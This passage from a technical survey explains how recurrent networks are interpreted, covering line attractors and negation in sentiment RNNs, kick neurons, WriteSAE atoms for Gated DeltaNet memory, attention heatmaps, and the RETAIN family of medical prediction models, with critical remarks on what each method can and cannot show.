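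- **Words:** positive words pushed the state one way along the curve and negative words pushed it the other way, while neutral words had little effect.

Such a curve of fixed points is called a line attractor. The network pulls the state back if it drifts off the curve, but the state can rest anywhere along it. The state's position on the curve is therefore a running count of positive words minus negative ones. The same mechanism appeared in GRUs, plain networks and a fourth design, on three sets of reviews, although one plain network oscillated instead.

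The straight-line approximation had an error of about 10% for a single step. Sun and Lu's expansion around a state of zero had a much larger error, though in a different LSTM. Even the smaller errors of the straight-line approximation accumulated over a review, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original, so it can't replace the trained LSTM. A linear network trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so counting is enough for most of the task.

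A count also ignores word order. This may not hurt accuracy on IMDB film reviews, where a simple model that adds up a weight for each word reached 88.5% and the LSTM reached 86.9%. On Yelp, the LSTM and GRU beat the simple model by 1.7 and 2.5 points, and a single line cannot explain that advantage.

With more than two classes, the line becomes a higher-dimensional shape. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, found that the states of GRUs that sorted news articles into three topics filled a rough triangle with one corner for each topic. Two dimensions are enough for three topics because only the differences between the topics' scores matter. The number of dimensions also depended on how strongly training penalised large weights, so the task alone does not determine the shape.

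### Negation moves the state off the line

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for the missing part. When they shuffled the words of each Yelp review, their GRU's accuracy fell by about four points, to near that of the word-counting model. They then measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words, once read, changed $J_{inp}$, the matrix that describes the network's response to the next word. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely".

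These words push the state off the line, into a region where the next words have different effects. After "not", positive words push the state less far in the positive direction, or push it in the negative direction. The state then returns to the line over five to ten words. This resembles the negation flag in the invented "not good" network.

Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in these movements, with average timescales of 2.6 and 4.3 words. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed both directions from the state at every step, the network could no longer handle context but still added up positive and negative words. They also built the mechanism into the word-counting model by letting 400 modifier words temporarily change the weights of the words after them. This change and similar effects for the beginning and end of a review raised the model's accuracy from 93.57% to 95.63%.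 The GRU reached 95.84%, so the additions recovered about 90% of the difference between the original word-counting model and the GRU.

The 2019 analysis missed these movements partly because they barely appear in the two directions with the most variance. A direction that the network uses for only a few words contributes little to the total variance, even if those words reverse the meaning of a sentence. The line can therefore account for 90% of the variance without explaining 90% of what the network does.

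### Orbits and kick neurons

Fixed points are less informative when a network depends on constant movement of its hidden state. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*. They trained plain recurrent networks, given only random noise as input, to produce sequences with the same statistics as those from a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model is always in one of a few hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on its state, and then randomly stays in that state or jumps to another.

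Without noise, the trained networks settled at a single fixed point wherever they started. With noise, the state travelled around a closed loop in one direction. It moved slowly through some regions, each with its own output probabilities, and quickly between them. One might instead expect such a network to have one fixed point for each hidden state and to jump between them when the noise is strong enough.

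Linearising around the one fixed point gave limited insight, since the noise kept the network away from it. Torre and colleagues instead started many short runs from each location and measured how many steps passed before the most likely output changed. It took more than eight steps in the slow regions, two to eight in the intermediate "kick zones", and fewer than two during crossings. Runs that started in a slow region diverged when they received different noise, but runs that started during a crossing stayed close together. The noise therefore affects when the network leaves a region, while the network's weights largely determine where it goes.

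They then looked for the neurons responsible in a 150-unit network trained on a model with two hidden states, and found two groups of three, one for each direction of crossing. The total input to these "kick neurons" was strongly negative in the slow regions, close to zero in the kick zones and positive during crossings. The network uses ReLUs, so the neurons are silent until noise lifts their input above zero. The three neurons in a group then excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 neurons, accumulate the noise and pass it on to the kick neurons.

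Silencing the kick neurons kept the network from leaving its current region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next region. Changing the noise that reached these neurons had similar effects, while changing the noise to unrelated neurons did not disrupt switching between regions.

The map of the whole state shows where the network leaves a slow region but not what makes it leave. The kick neurons make it leave, but their activity would be hard to interpret without the map, because they are distinguished by where on the loop their input crosses zero. The six kick neurons alone don't explain the switching, because they depend on dozens of other neurons that accumulate the noise. For more densely connected hidden Markov models, the networks combined several such loops. These results come from small networks without gates, and an LSTM or GRU might solve the problem differently.

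### Sparse autoencoders

A few slow directions may be enough to describe a sentiment classifier, but a language model needs many more features. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the model's internal vectors from a small number of parts:

$$x \approx \sum_i a_i\,d_i$$

The directions $d_i$, called atoms, are the same for every input, while the coefficients $a_i$ vary, and the training method keeps most of them at zero. Atoms usually far outnumber coordinates, as superposition requires. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes how the toy results on superposition led researchers to apply this kind of method to real models.

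Suppose a two-cell state is (0.7, 0.7) and the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The state could be a mixture of the first two atoms or the third alone. The autoencoder uses the third because it needs only one coefficient. But the recurrent network may still use the state as two separate properties, so we have to test whether an atom matches a property the network uses.

### Replacing what one token writes

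The recurrent layers in current language models store a matrix, and ordinary sparse autoencoders are not well suited to it. In Gated DeltaNet, each token adds an outer product $k v^\top$ to the matrix, scaled by a gate. The outer product's entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $k_i v_j$, so $k = (1, 2)$ and $v = (3, 1)$ give the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). An ordinary autoencoder would flatten the stored matrix into a long vector, and its atoms could mix contributions from several tokens.

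WriteSAE, which Young published in May 2026, learns atoms with the same form as a single update. For Gated DeltaNet, whose memory matrices are 128 by 128, each atom is an outer product of two vectors, so it needs 256 numbers instead of 16,384. Young adapted the atoms to Mamba-2 and RWKV-7, whose updates have different structures.

The main experiments used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with Gated DeltaNet layers. At a chosen token, Young replaced the model's own update with the most active atom and let the model continue. He then measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from those of the unaltered model. For comparison, he repeated the test with the update deleted and with a random atom in its place.

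The learned atom did better than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, and at 88.1% of positions in Mamba-2. The size of the improvement varied by layer. The median disturbance with the atom was 37% of that with deletion in one layer, but 73% and 71% in the other two.

The special form of the atoms also made no difference in Gated DeltaNet. Young trained an ordinary autoencoder on the flattened matrix and reduced each of its atoms to the nearest outer product. In one layer, these atoms beat deletion at 91.4% of positions, and WriteSAE's atoms did so at 91.3%. In Mamba-2, WriteSAE's atoms did better in the same comparison, at 82.9% against 76.3%.

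### Predicting the effect on the output

Young also derived a formula for how much an atom with halves $v$ and $w$ changes the score of a candidate next token:

$$\Delta \ell \approx G\,(w \cdot q)\,(v \cdot u)$$

The vector $q$ is the query a later token uses to read the memory, and $u$ contains the candidate token's output weights. Therefore, $w \cdot q$ is large if the later token reads what the atom wrote, and $v \cdot u$ is large if that content favours the candidate. The factor $G$ mainly reflects how much the forget gates have preserved in between.

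The formula matched the measured changes with a median R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. The main text says the formula has no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, Young estimated $G$ from the measurements, separately for each combination of prompt, atom and token. The 0.98 therefore does not show how well the formula would predict a new case.

In a harder test, Young used the formula to choose what to write at one position in order to raise a given token's score. The score moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the change was only 0.16.

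Stronger edits could control the generated text in some cases. Young wrote the chosen direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own updates. For target tokens that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, this raised the share of continuations containing the target from 33.3% to 100%. Across all four kinds of target, the share rose from 8.3% to 25%. The successful group made up 300 of the 1,200 trials, which accounts for the entire 25%, so the target never appeared in the other 900.

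Young reports several failures:

- **Different training seeds:** when he trained the autoencoder again from different random starting values, fewer than 1% of the atoms closely matched one from the earlier run. The numbers of atoms in two broad classes were much more stable.
- **A larger model:** in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the atom beat deletion at 48% of 600 positions, which is no better than chance. The autoencoder had reconstructed this model's memory more accurately than the smaller model's, so good reconstruction does not guarantee usable replacements.
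- **Other designs:** the formula had a negative R² in both Mamba-2 and the larger Qwen model, which means that always predicting the average change would have worked better. In RWKV-7, the atoms beat deletion at only 45.3% of positions, although the paper's discussion says that they did better than deletion there too.

### Choosing how to divide the state

An account of the whole state can cover much more of a computation than an account of a single cell. The line and the two modifier directions describe how a sentiment network responds to almost every word, while a quote cell concerns only quotations. The disadvantage is that someone has to choose how to divide the state. The architecture defines the cells, so two researchers who examine cell 988 of the same LSTM see the same values, but two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can return almost entirely different atoms. In Gated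 DeltaNet, though, single entries of the state are a less natural choice than the cells of an LSTM, because the entries all share one forget gate.

Other methods divide the state differently. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, look for patterns of activity that recur across the whole population of units. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate the state as a sum of terms, each tying an item to its position. In a variety of networks, including GRUs that reverse lists of letters, they replaced the part that reads the input with a single equation, and the networks' behaviour remained largely unchanged. The method accounts for the entire vector, but the researcher must first propose what the positions are, such as places counted from the start of the list.

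Most of these methods assume that features correspond to directions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found an exception in GRUs that repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. In the smallest networks, the update gates closed gradually over the sequence, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. The number 7.35 similarly stores the digits 7, 3 and 5 at different scales along the same line, and reading the 3 requires removing the 7 first.

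To test this, they edited the stored state to change one or more symbols, and checked whether the network then produced the intended sequence. They made one kind of edit assuming that each position in the sequence had its own directions, and another assuming that each position had its own scale. The table shows how often each kind of edit succeeded.

| Cells in the GRU | Separate directions | Separate scales |
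|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

Searching only for directions would have missed how the small networks store symbols. In the two largest networks, both kinds of edit worked at least 91% of the time, so a successful edit does not prove that a decomposition is the only valid one.

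## Building attention into a recurrent network

Explaining the hidden state of a trained network requires choosing how to divide it. A designer can avoid that choice by building a network that divides each prediction among the positions of the sequence as part of its computation. Attention is the best-known way to do this, although its inventors developed it to improve translation rather than to explain predictions.

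### Attention over hidden states

Early neural translation systems had two recurrent networks. An encoder read the source sentence and stored it in one fixed-size vector, and a decoder wrote the translation from that vector. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this fixed size was why such systems did badly on long sentences. Their system keeps the encoder's hidden state at every word and gives the decoder a new weighted sum of these states for each word it writes.

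Let $h_j$ be the encoder's state at source word $j$, and $s_{i-1}$ the decoder's state just before it writes word $i$. The system then takes four steps:

1. **Score each state.** $e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j)$, where training sets the vector $v$ and the matrices $W$ and $U$. This is the additive form of attention, because it adds the two states after multiplying each by a matrix.
2. **Normalise the scores.** A softmax turns them into attention weights, $\alpha_{ij} = \exp(e_{ij}) / \sum_k \exp(e_{ik})$, which add up to 1.
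3. **Form the context vector.** $c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$.
4. **Predict.** The decoder computes the probabilities for word $i$ from $c_i$, its own state and the word it wrote last.

Scores of 0, 1 and 2, for example, give weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The weights always add up to 1, even if no position contains anything useful, so one can rise only if others fall. The system learns the scoring formula together with everything else, without labels showing which source words match which translated words.

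A network that makes one prediction for a whole sequence needs no decoder. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi, 2020) describes this simpler version of attention. It scores each state $h_j$ by $e_j = w_\alpha \cdot h_j + b_\alpha$ and predicts $\hat{y} = w_{out} \cdot c + b_{out}$ from a single context vector $c$.

Adding attention raised the translation system's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 after training on sentences of up to 50 words. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, the system with attention scored 21.50, still above the older design. In one long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, the older system turned "his status as a health care worker" into the French for "his state of health", while the system with attention translated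 it correctly.

### How the weights became a map of information flow

The attention weights for a translation form a grid, with a row for each translated word and a column for each source word. Bahdanau and colleagues printed these grids as greyscale heatmaps. Most of the large weights lay along the diagonal, since English and French mostly share their word order. French reverses the order of "European Economic Area", and the weights followed that reversal. "Zone" drew on "Area", "économique" on "Economic", and "européenne" on "European". For the article in "l'homme", the weight fell on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the article depends on the noun.

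Three of the four published heatmaps came from randomly selected sentences, which makes them better evidence than hand-picked ones. Bahdanau and colleagues took the weights to show which source positions were more important for each translated word. They also described the information as spread over the encoder's states, from which the decoder can retrieve what it needs. On this reading, a heatmap looks like a map of information flow, in which each bright square marks a word whose content reached the output. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) state this common reading more generally in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, writing that each weight directly indicates a feature vector's importance relative to the others.

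In a recurrent encoder, the vector at a word also contains information about other words. Bahdanau and colleagues expected each vector to represent mainly the nearby words, because recurrent networks tend to represent recent inputs better. How narrow that range is depends on what the gates have learned to keep.

A hypothetical network shows how misleading a heatmap can be. It has one cell, which updates by $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, and the input $x_t$ is nonzero only for the word "great".

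| Word | Input | Hidden state | Attention weight | Weight × state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| food | 0 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| here | 0 | 0.81 | 0.7 | 0.57 |

The context vector is 0.85, all of it from "great", but a heatmap of the weights would highlight "here". The heatmap correctly shows which state the prediction draws on most, but not which word that state's content came from.

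The weight also does not show what the state contains. In the version with one prediction, position $j$ adds $\alpha_j\,(w_{out} \cdot h_j)$ to the output. If the state has no component along $w_{out}$, the position adds nothing, however large its weight. If $w_{out} \cdot h_j$ is negative, a larger weight lowers the output. The next section covers experiments on how much this matters in trained networks.

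Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroView-RNN*, closed this second gap without attention. Their network passes every hidden state to one linear classifier, which has separate weights for each cell at each time step:

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(h_t)$$

The score $s$ of a class is therefore exactly the sum of one share per time step. On most of the fixed-length series they tested, the design beat ordinary networks, especially on series with more time steps. On the Fungi dataset, for example, it reached 99.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best ordinary network. On film reviews, its GRU version was slightly less accurate than an ordinary GRU, at 90.1% against 91.9%. A possible reason is that the fortieth position of a review can contain any word, so a weight tied to that position means little. The first gap remains because each state still depends on the one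 before, so a large share at step 40 may come from something that happened at step 10.

### RETAIN in five steps

RETAIN avoids this mixing by producing the vectors with a simple formula and their weights with recurrent networks, the reverse of standard attention.

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed the network for medical records, in which each visit is a set of codes for diagnoses, medications and procedures. The input $x_j$ for visit $j$ contains a 1 for every code recorded at that visit and a 0 for every other code. To make a prediction after visit $i$, the network works as follows:

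1. **Embed each visit.** $v_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$. Each column of $W_{emb}$ is the vector for one code, so $v_j$ is the sum of the vectors for the codes recorded at that visit.
2. **Weight the visits.** A recurrent network reads the visits backwards, from $v_i$ to $v_1$, and produces a state $g_j$ at each. The scores $e_j = w_\alpha \cdot g_j + b_\alpha$ go through a softmax, which gives each visit one weight, $\alpha_j$.
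3. **Weight the coordinates.** Another recurrent network also reads the visits backwards and produces states $h_j$. From these, RETAIN computes $\beta_j = \tanh(W_\beta h_j + b_\beta)$, a vector with one number between −1 and 1 for each coordinate of the embedding.
4. **Form the context vector.** $c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_j\,\beta_j \odot v_j$.
5. **Predict.** $\hat{y}_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W c_i + b)$. For a single yes-or-no outcome such as heart failure, σ replaces the softmax.

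No visit's vector contains anything from another visit. The order of the visits can affect the prediction only through α and β.

Choi and colleagues had the networks read backwards partly to imitate doctors, who they say work from the present to the past. Another reason is that reading backwards lets the score $e_1$ and the vector $\beta_1$ change as new visits arrive. A network that reads forwards has seen only the first visit when it computes them, so they would be the same for every later prediction. The disadvantage of reading backwards is that $\beta_j$ depends only on visit $j$ and the visits after it, so the patient's history cannot change how RETAIN weights the coordinates of the latest visit.

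### What one code contributes

Since steps 4 and 5 use only sums and products before the final softmax, the score splits exactly among the codes. Substituting the context vector into $W c_i$ gives

$$W c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_j\,W(\beta_j \odot v_j)$$

The visit vector is itself a sum over codes, $v_j = \sum_k x_{j,k}\,W_{emb}[:,k]$, where $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the column for code $k$. Substituting this as well gives one term for every code at every visit:

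$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\,W(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k])\,x_{j,k}$$

This is the contribution of code $k$ at visit $j$. The contributions and the bias $b$ add up to the score that goes into the final function. If that function is σ, a contribution of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the outcome by $e^{0.12}$, or about 1.13.

Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, $W = (1, 2)$, and a code with the embedding (0.4, 0.2) appears at two visits:

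| Visit | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\beta \odot$ embedding | Multiplied by $W$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 0.7 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 | 0 |
| Earlier | 0.3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.12 |

The recent visit has more than twice the weight of the earlier one but contributes nothing. This example shows that the largest α can belong to a visit with no contribution, so contributions have to be calculated with the full formula. Choi and colleagues, however, write that finding the visits that contribute is a straightforward matter of looking for the largest α.

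β applies to coordinates of the embedding, and all the codes at a visit share it, although Choi and colleagues call it the "variable-level" attention. Suppose the recent visit also has a code with the embedding (0.2, −0.4). Its contribution is 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.35, while the other code's contribution was 0 with the same α and β. The values of β are therefore no easier to interpret on their own than the values of α.

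### The heart-failure study

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on records from Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group. The task was to predict a heart failure diagnosis from the preceding 18 months of visits. The data covered 3,884 patients who received the diagnosis and 28,903 who did not. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis than to a randomly chosen patient without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

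| Model | Input | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Counts of each code | 0.7900 |
| Feed-forward network | Counts of each code | 0.8256 |
| Two-layer GRU | Visits in order | 0.8706 |
| Attention over recurrent states, weights from a feed-forward network | Visits in order | 0.8624 |
| Attention over recurrent states, weights from a backward recurrent network | Visits in order | 0.8717 |
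| RETAIN | Visits in order | 0.8705 |

RETAIN matched the GRU on this task, so its readable structure did not reduce accuracy here. The standard error of each recurrent result is about 0.008, too large to rank the four recurrent models. The feed-forward network, which ignores order just as logistic regression does, closes nearly half of the gap between logistic regression and RETAIN, so using order explains only part of RETAIN's lead. RETAIN took longer to train because it needed about 30 passes through the data, compared with about 10 for the GRU, at a similar time per pass.

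The table doesn't show whether β is necessary for accuracy. Choi and colleagues describe the model that scored 0.8717 as a reduced RETAIN with visit weights only, but it also embeds the visits with a recurrent network, so its visit vectors mix information across visits. A proper test would remove β and keep the linear embedding.

The evidence that the contributions are informative comes from one patient, who had skin problems for some time, then developed an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries, and was finally diagnosed with heart failure. RETAIN predicted a risk of 0.2474, about twice the share of cases in the data. The recent heart codes contributed a lot to this prediction, while the skin codes contributed little.

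Choi and colleagues then changed the record in two ways. When they reversed the order of the visits, so that the heart problems came first, the predicted risk fell to 0.090. The heart codes still contributed positively, but less. Logistic regression on code counts would have given the same risk for both orders. When they instead added two kinds of medication that treat an irregular heartbeat, the predicted risk fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165, and the medications contributed negatively.

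These results are plausible, and the reversed record shows that the network uses order. But a single patient cannot establish how often the contributions look sensible, and even contributions that look sensible may not be faithful to the network's computation.

### What the contributions leave out

For a given patient, the contributions add up to the score by construction. A user will naturally also want to know what would happen if a code were absent, and the formula answers this only if α and β stay fixed. In reality both depend on the codes. Writing $s$ for the score, the product rule gives its full response to a small change in one input:

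$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{j,k}} = \alpha_j W(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]) + \sum_{l} \left[ \frac{\partial \alpha_l}{\partial x_{j,k}}\, W(\beta_l \odot v_l) + \alpha_l\, W\!\left(\frac{\partial \beta_l}{\partial x_{j,k}} \odot v_l\right) \right]$$

The contribution formula keeps the first term and drops the sum, which contains everything the code does by changing the weights.

In the version of the two-visit example with only the one repeated code, the code's contribution in the recent visit is 0, so the formula predicts that removing it from that visit won't change the score. But removing it can change the visit weights, which are computed again without it. If the weights change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6, the earlier visit's contribution rises from 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Removing the code then raises the score by 0.12, even though its contribution was 0.

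Relevance propagation has the same limitation when it gives gates no relevance. With α and β as the gates, it would assign each code exactly the contribution in the formula.

The medication test shows, in a real record, that codes affect the prediction through the weights α and β. When Choi and colleagues added the two medications, the contributions of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit also fell. Part of the drop in risk therefore came through the weights, and the medications' own contributions do not include that part.

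Absent codes also contribute nothing, because $x_{j,k}$ is 0. A doctor may find it reassuring that a patient has never had high blood pressure, but RETAIN can represent this only through the bias and the weights.

The contributions also do not measure the effects of treatment. Choi and colleagues say the medication result suggests that proper medication can help reduce the patient's risk, but the network learned only that patients with such prescriptions in their records had fewer later diagnoses than otherwise similar patients. Those patients may have been under closer care, or healthier in ways the codes do not record. Adding a medication to a record changes the network's prediction, but finding out whether giving the medication would change the patient's risk requires a clinical trial or a study designed to separate cause from correlation.

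### Glucose readings and intensive care

De Bois and colleagues adapted RETAIN to forecast blood glucose 30 minutes ahead in people with diabetes. The input was three hours of glucose readings, carbohydrate intake and insulin doses, at five-minute intervals. They used data on six people with type 2 diabetes and six with type 1. The table shows the average error in mg/dL (root mean squared error, lower is better).

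| Model | Type 2 | Type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 24.45 | 23.87 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 21.97 | 21.43 |
| LSTM | 19.27 | 19.68 |
| Convolutional network | 18.51 | 19.27 |
| RETAIN | 19.49 | 20.29 |

RETAIN was slightly less accurate than the other neural networks and more accurate than the trees. The comparison with the trees is uneven because the neural networks first trained on other patients' data, while the trees had only the target patient's data. De Bois and colleagues also found no benefit from reading backwards and had their version read forwards. They conclude that the reading order should depend on the task.

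To study the network's average behaviour, they needed a measure in which positive and negative contributions do not cancel out. If a glucose reading contributes +5 to one forecast and −5 to another, its average contribution is 0. They therefore divided the absolute value of each contribution by the sum of the absolute values of all contributions to the same forecast, which gives a share between 0 and 1.

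By this measure, carbohydrates and insulin stopped mattering after about 40 minutes and glucose readings after about an hour. Even the largest share for any older input in the test data was close to zero. When a person ate or injected insulin, both the event and the moment just before it had high shares. De Bois and colleagues conclude that RETAIN does not use anything older than an hour. Their earlier models did benefit from a longer history, so ignoring it could explain RETAIN's slightly larger errors.

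The contributions alone do not establish this, because older inputs can still affect the forecast through α and β. In a version that processes the inputs in forward order, a meal two hours ago can change the weights of every later reading even if its own contribution is zero. Removing the older inputs and measuring the error would settle the question. The contributions also depend on which value of each signal is set to zero. De Bois and colleagues rescaled each signal to have an average of zero, so a reading exactly at the average contributes nothing, whatever its weight.

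Intensive care is a harder setting, with continuous measurements from one stay instead of separate visits. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) compares RETAIN with four attribution methods on such data. RETAIN's scores changed smoothly over time, as patients' measurements usually do, while two of the other methods produced abrupt jumps. But RETAIN's scores fell within a narrow range, which made it hard to tell important measurements from unimportant ones. In one example, RETAIN gave nearly every feature a high importance score after onset, which the paper considers a violation of causal order.

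Real records rarely come with a known correct explanation, so simulated data are useful here. *What went wrong and when?* (2020) describes a test with three series, in which the label switches from 0 to 1 as soon as a spike occurs in one particular series. Spikes in the other two have no effect. A good explanation should mark only the relevant series, and only at the time of its spike. An explanation that rates everything after the switch as important would fail the test.

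### Contributions that users can edit

RetainEX is a revised RETAIN in which doctors can change the contributions as well as read them. Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *RetainVis*, built it together with a visual tool for exploring patients' records. It differs from RETAIN in three respects:

- **Reading direction:** the networks that produce α and β read the visits both forwards and backwards, so the weights at each visit can depend on the whole record.
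- **Time:** these networks also receive the number of days since the previous visit, in three different forms.
- **Embeddings:** there are two embedding matrices. One supplies the vectors from which the network computes α and β, and the other supplies the vectors that it weights and adds up.

Kwon and colleagues trained the models on six months of Korean insurance records to predict later diagnoses:

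| Model | AUC, heart failure | AUC, cataract |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.906 | 0.953 |
| RETAIN | 0.905 | 0.959 |
| RetainEX without time intervals | 0.946 | 0.975 |
| RetainEX | 0.954 | 0.975 |

RETAIN again matched a GRU, on data from a different country and health system, and RetainEX clearly beat both. RetainEX without time intervals outperformed RETAIN, which Kwon and colleagues credit to the second embedding matrix. But that version also processes its input in both directions, so either change could be responsible.

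The second matrix supplies the weighted vectors, so the tool can edit it without changing α or β. A user selects codes whose contributions should rise or fall, and the tool adjusts only this matrix to minimise $\exp(-s_{pos} + s_{neg})$, where $s_{pos}$ and $s_{neg}$ are the summed contributions of the codes that should rise and fall, respectively. The adjustment takes less than a second.

In a case study, the network had assigned a risk of only 0.076 to a patient who later developed heart failure. The patient's record mixed signs of heart disease with serious injuries. The analyst deleted the injuries and related medications, moved the visits closer together and set the tool to raise the contributions of four heart-related codes. The risk rose to 0.600. Because the record, the dates and the network all changed at once, the result does not show which of them had kept the original risk low.

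The edited contributions are still the actual terms of the network's sum, because the edit changes the network itself. The user gets a network whose contributions agree with medical opinion, which may or may not predict better. Kwon and colleagues report that after retraining on one or two patients, the average predicted risk in a test set rose from 0.812 to 0.814. They call this an improvement in performance, but it is one only if the predicted risk rose for the patients who actually had the outcome.

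One medical expert thought that scoring every code gives doctors more to check and could slow their decisions, and another found some of the tool's displays hard to interpret at first. Both would have preferred a system that picks out a few points worth attention and shows the reasons only on request.

### Keeping variables and rhythms apart

Other designs keep the recurrent network but restrict how information mixes inside it. In 2019, Tian Guo, Tao Lin and Nino Antulov-Fantulin published an LSTM for multivariate series in which each variable has its own part of the hidden state. In one version, each part receives information only from its own variable. If one variable is temperature, an attention weight on its part concerns only temperature, although it still covers all the temperatures up to that point.

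The Temporal Fusion Transformer, which Bryan Lim and colleagues introduced the same year for forecasting, weights the input variables at each time step before an LSTM layer and weights the time steps in an attention layer after it. The variable weights are easier to interpret than the attention weights because they apply to inputs that the LSTM has not yet combined across time steps.

A design from 2026 separates patterns of memory instead of variables. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ParaRNN*, build a layer from many small recurrent units, usually with two cells each, that run side by side without influencing one another. A final matrix combines their states:

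$$h_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} W_f^{(k)}\,h_t^{(k)}$$

Here $h_t^{(k)}$ is the state of unit $k$ and $W_f^{(k)}$ is the part of the matrix that applies to that unit. If a unit's update is linear, the eigenvalues of its recurrent matrix show how it retains past inputs. A real eigenvalue $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 produces simple decay, weighting an input from $n$ steps ago by $\lambda^n$, as a constant forget gate would. A pair of complex eigenvalues produces a fading oscillation, with a factor of $\gamma^n \cos(n\theta)$ within each cell.

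For hourly temperatures, suppose $\gamma = 0.98$ and $\theta = 2\pi/24$, which gives a period of 24 hours. A reading from 12 hours ago is then multiplied by −0.78, and one from 24 hours ago by 0.62. The unit's daily rhythm can be read directly from $\gamma$ and $\theta$. A single linear cell with a constant forget gate cannot produce this oscillation, so Cai and colleagues recommend at least two cells per unit. They prove that, up to a change of coordinates, a recurrent matrix made of two-by-two blocks can approximate almost any other recurrent matrix arbitrarily closely, whereas a diagonal one cannot.

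After training on two forecasting datasets, the recurrent matrices of ordinary recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs had only simple decays and simple waves, and waves were more common.

The same restriction works in gated networks. In an ordinary LSTM with 128 cells, each gate depends on all 128 coordinates of the previous hidden state, but with units of two cells, it depends on only two. The table compares accuracy in per cent with and without the restriction.

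| Task | Plain | Plain, small units | LSTM | LSTM, small units | GRU | GRU, small units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, pixels in scrambled order | 90.3 | 93.9 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| Colour photographs, pixel by pixel | 31.8 | 36.4 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 70.6 | 70.1 |
| Movements of a worm | 43.3 | 43.6 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 42.8 | 43.3 |

On these tasks, the connections that make an LSTM hard to explain added almost nothing to its accuracy. But none of the tasks involved language, where cells such as the English network's number units rely on other cells to control their gates.

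The interpretation of the units as decays and waves is less well supported than the network's accuracy. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this interpretation becomes less direct when the units are nonlinear, as they are with tanh. The influence of one step on the next is then $\lambda$ times the slope of tanh, which depends on the data, so a unit whose eigenvalue suggests a long memory may forget quickly when its input is large. The networks in the forecasting experiments also had two layers each, so the units in the upper layer received the mixed output of the lower one. A feed-forward network replaced the final matrix, and if that network is nonlinear, the output is no longer a sum with one term per unit.

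## Whether attention weights show why a prediction was made

In the invented example of "great food here", the largest attention weight fell on "here", although everything in the context vector came from "great". Such a network is easy to construct by hand, but the example does not show how often training produces one. That frequency matters because engineers still present recurrent networks with attention as explainable. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) places attention on top of a BiLSTM and describes tokens with higher weights as contributing more to the final representation. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) applies the same design to predict how long a machine will keep working, and uses the weights for heatmaps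 over 30 operating cycles.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on BiLSTMs with attention, trained to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

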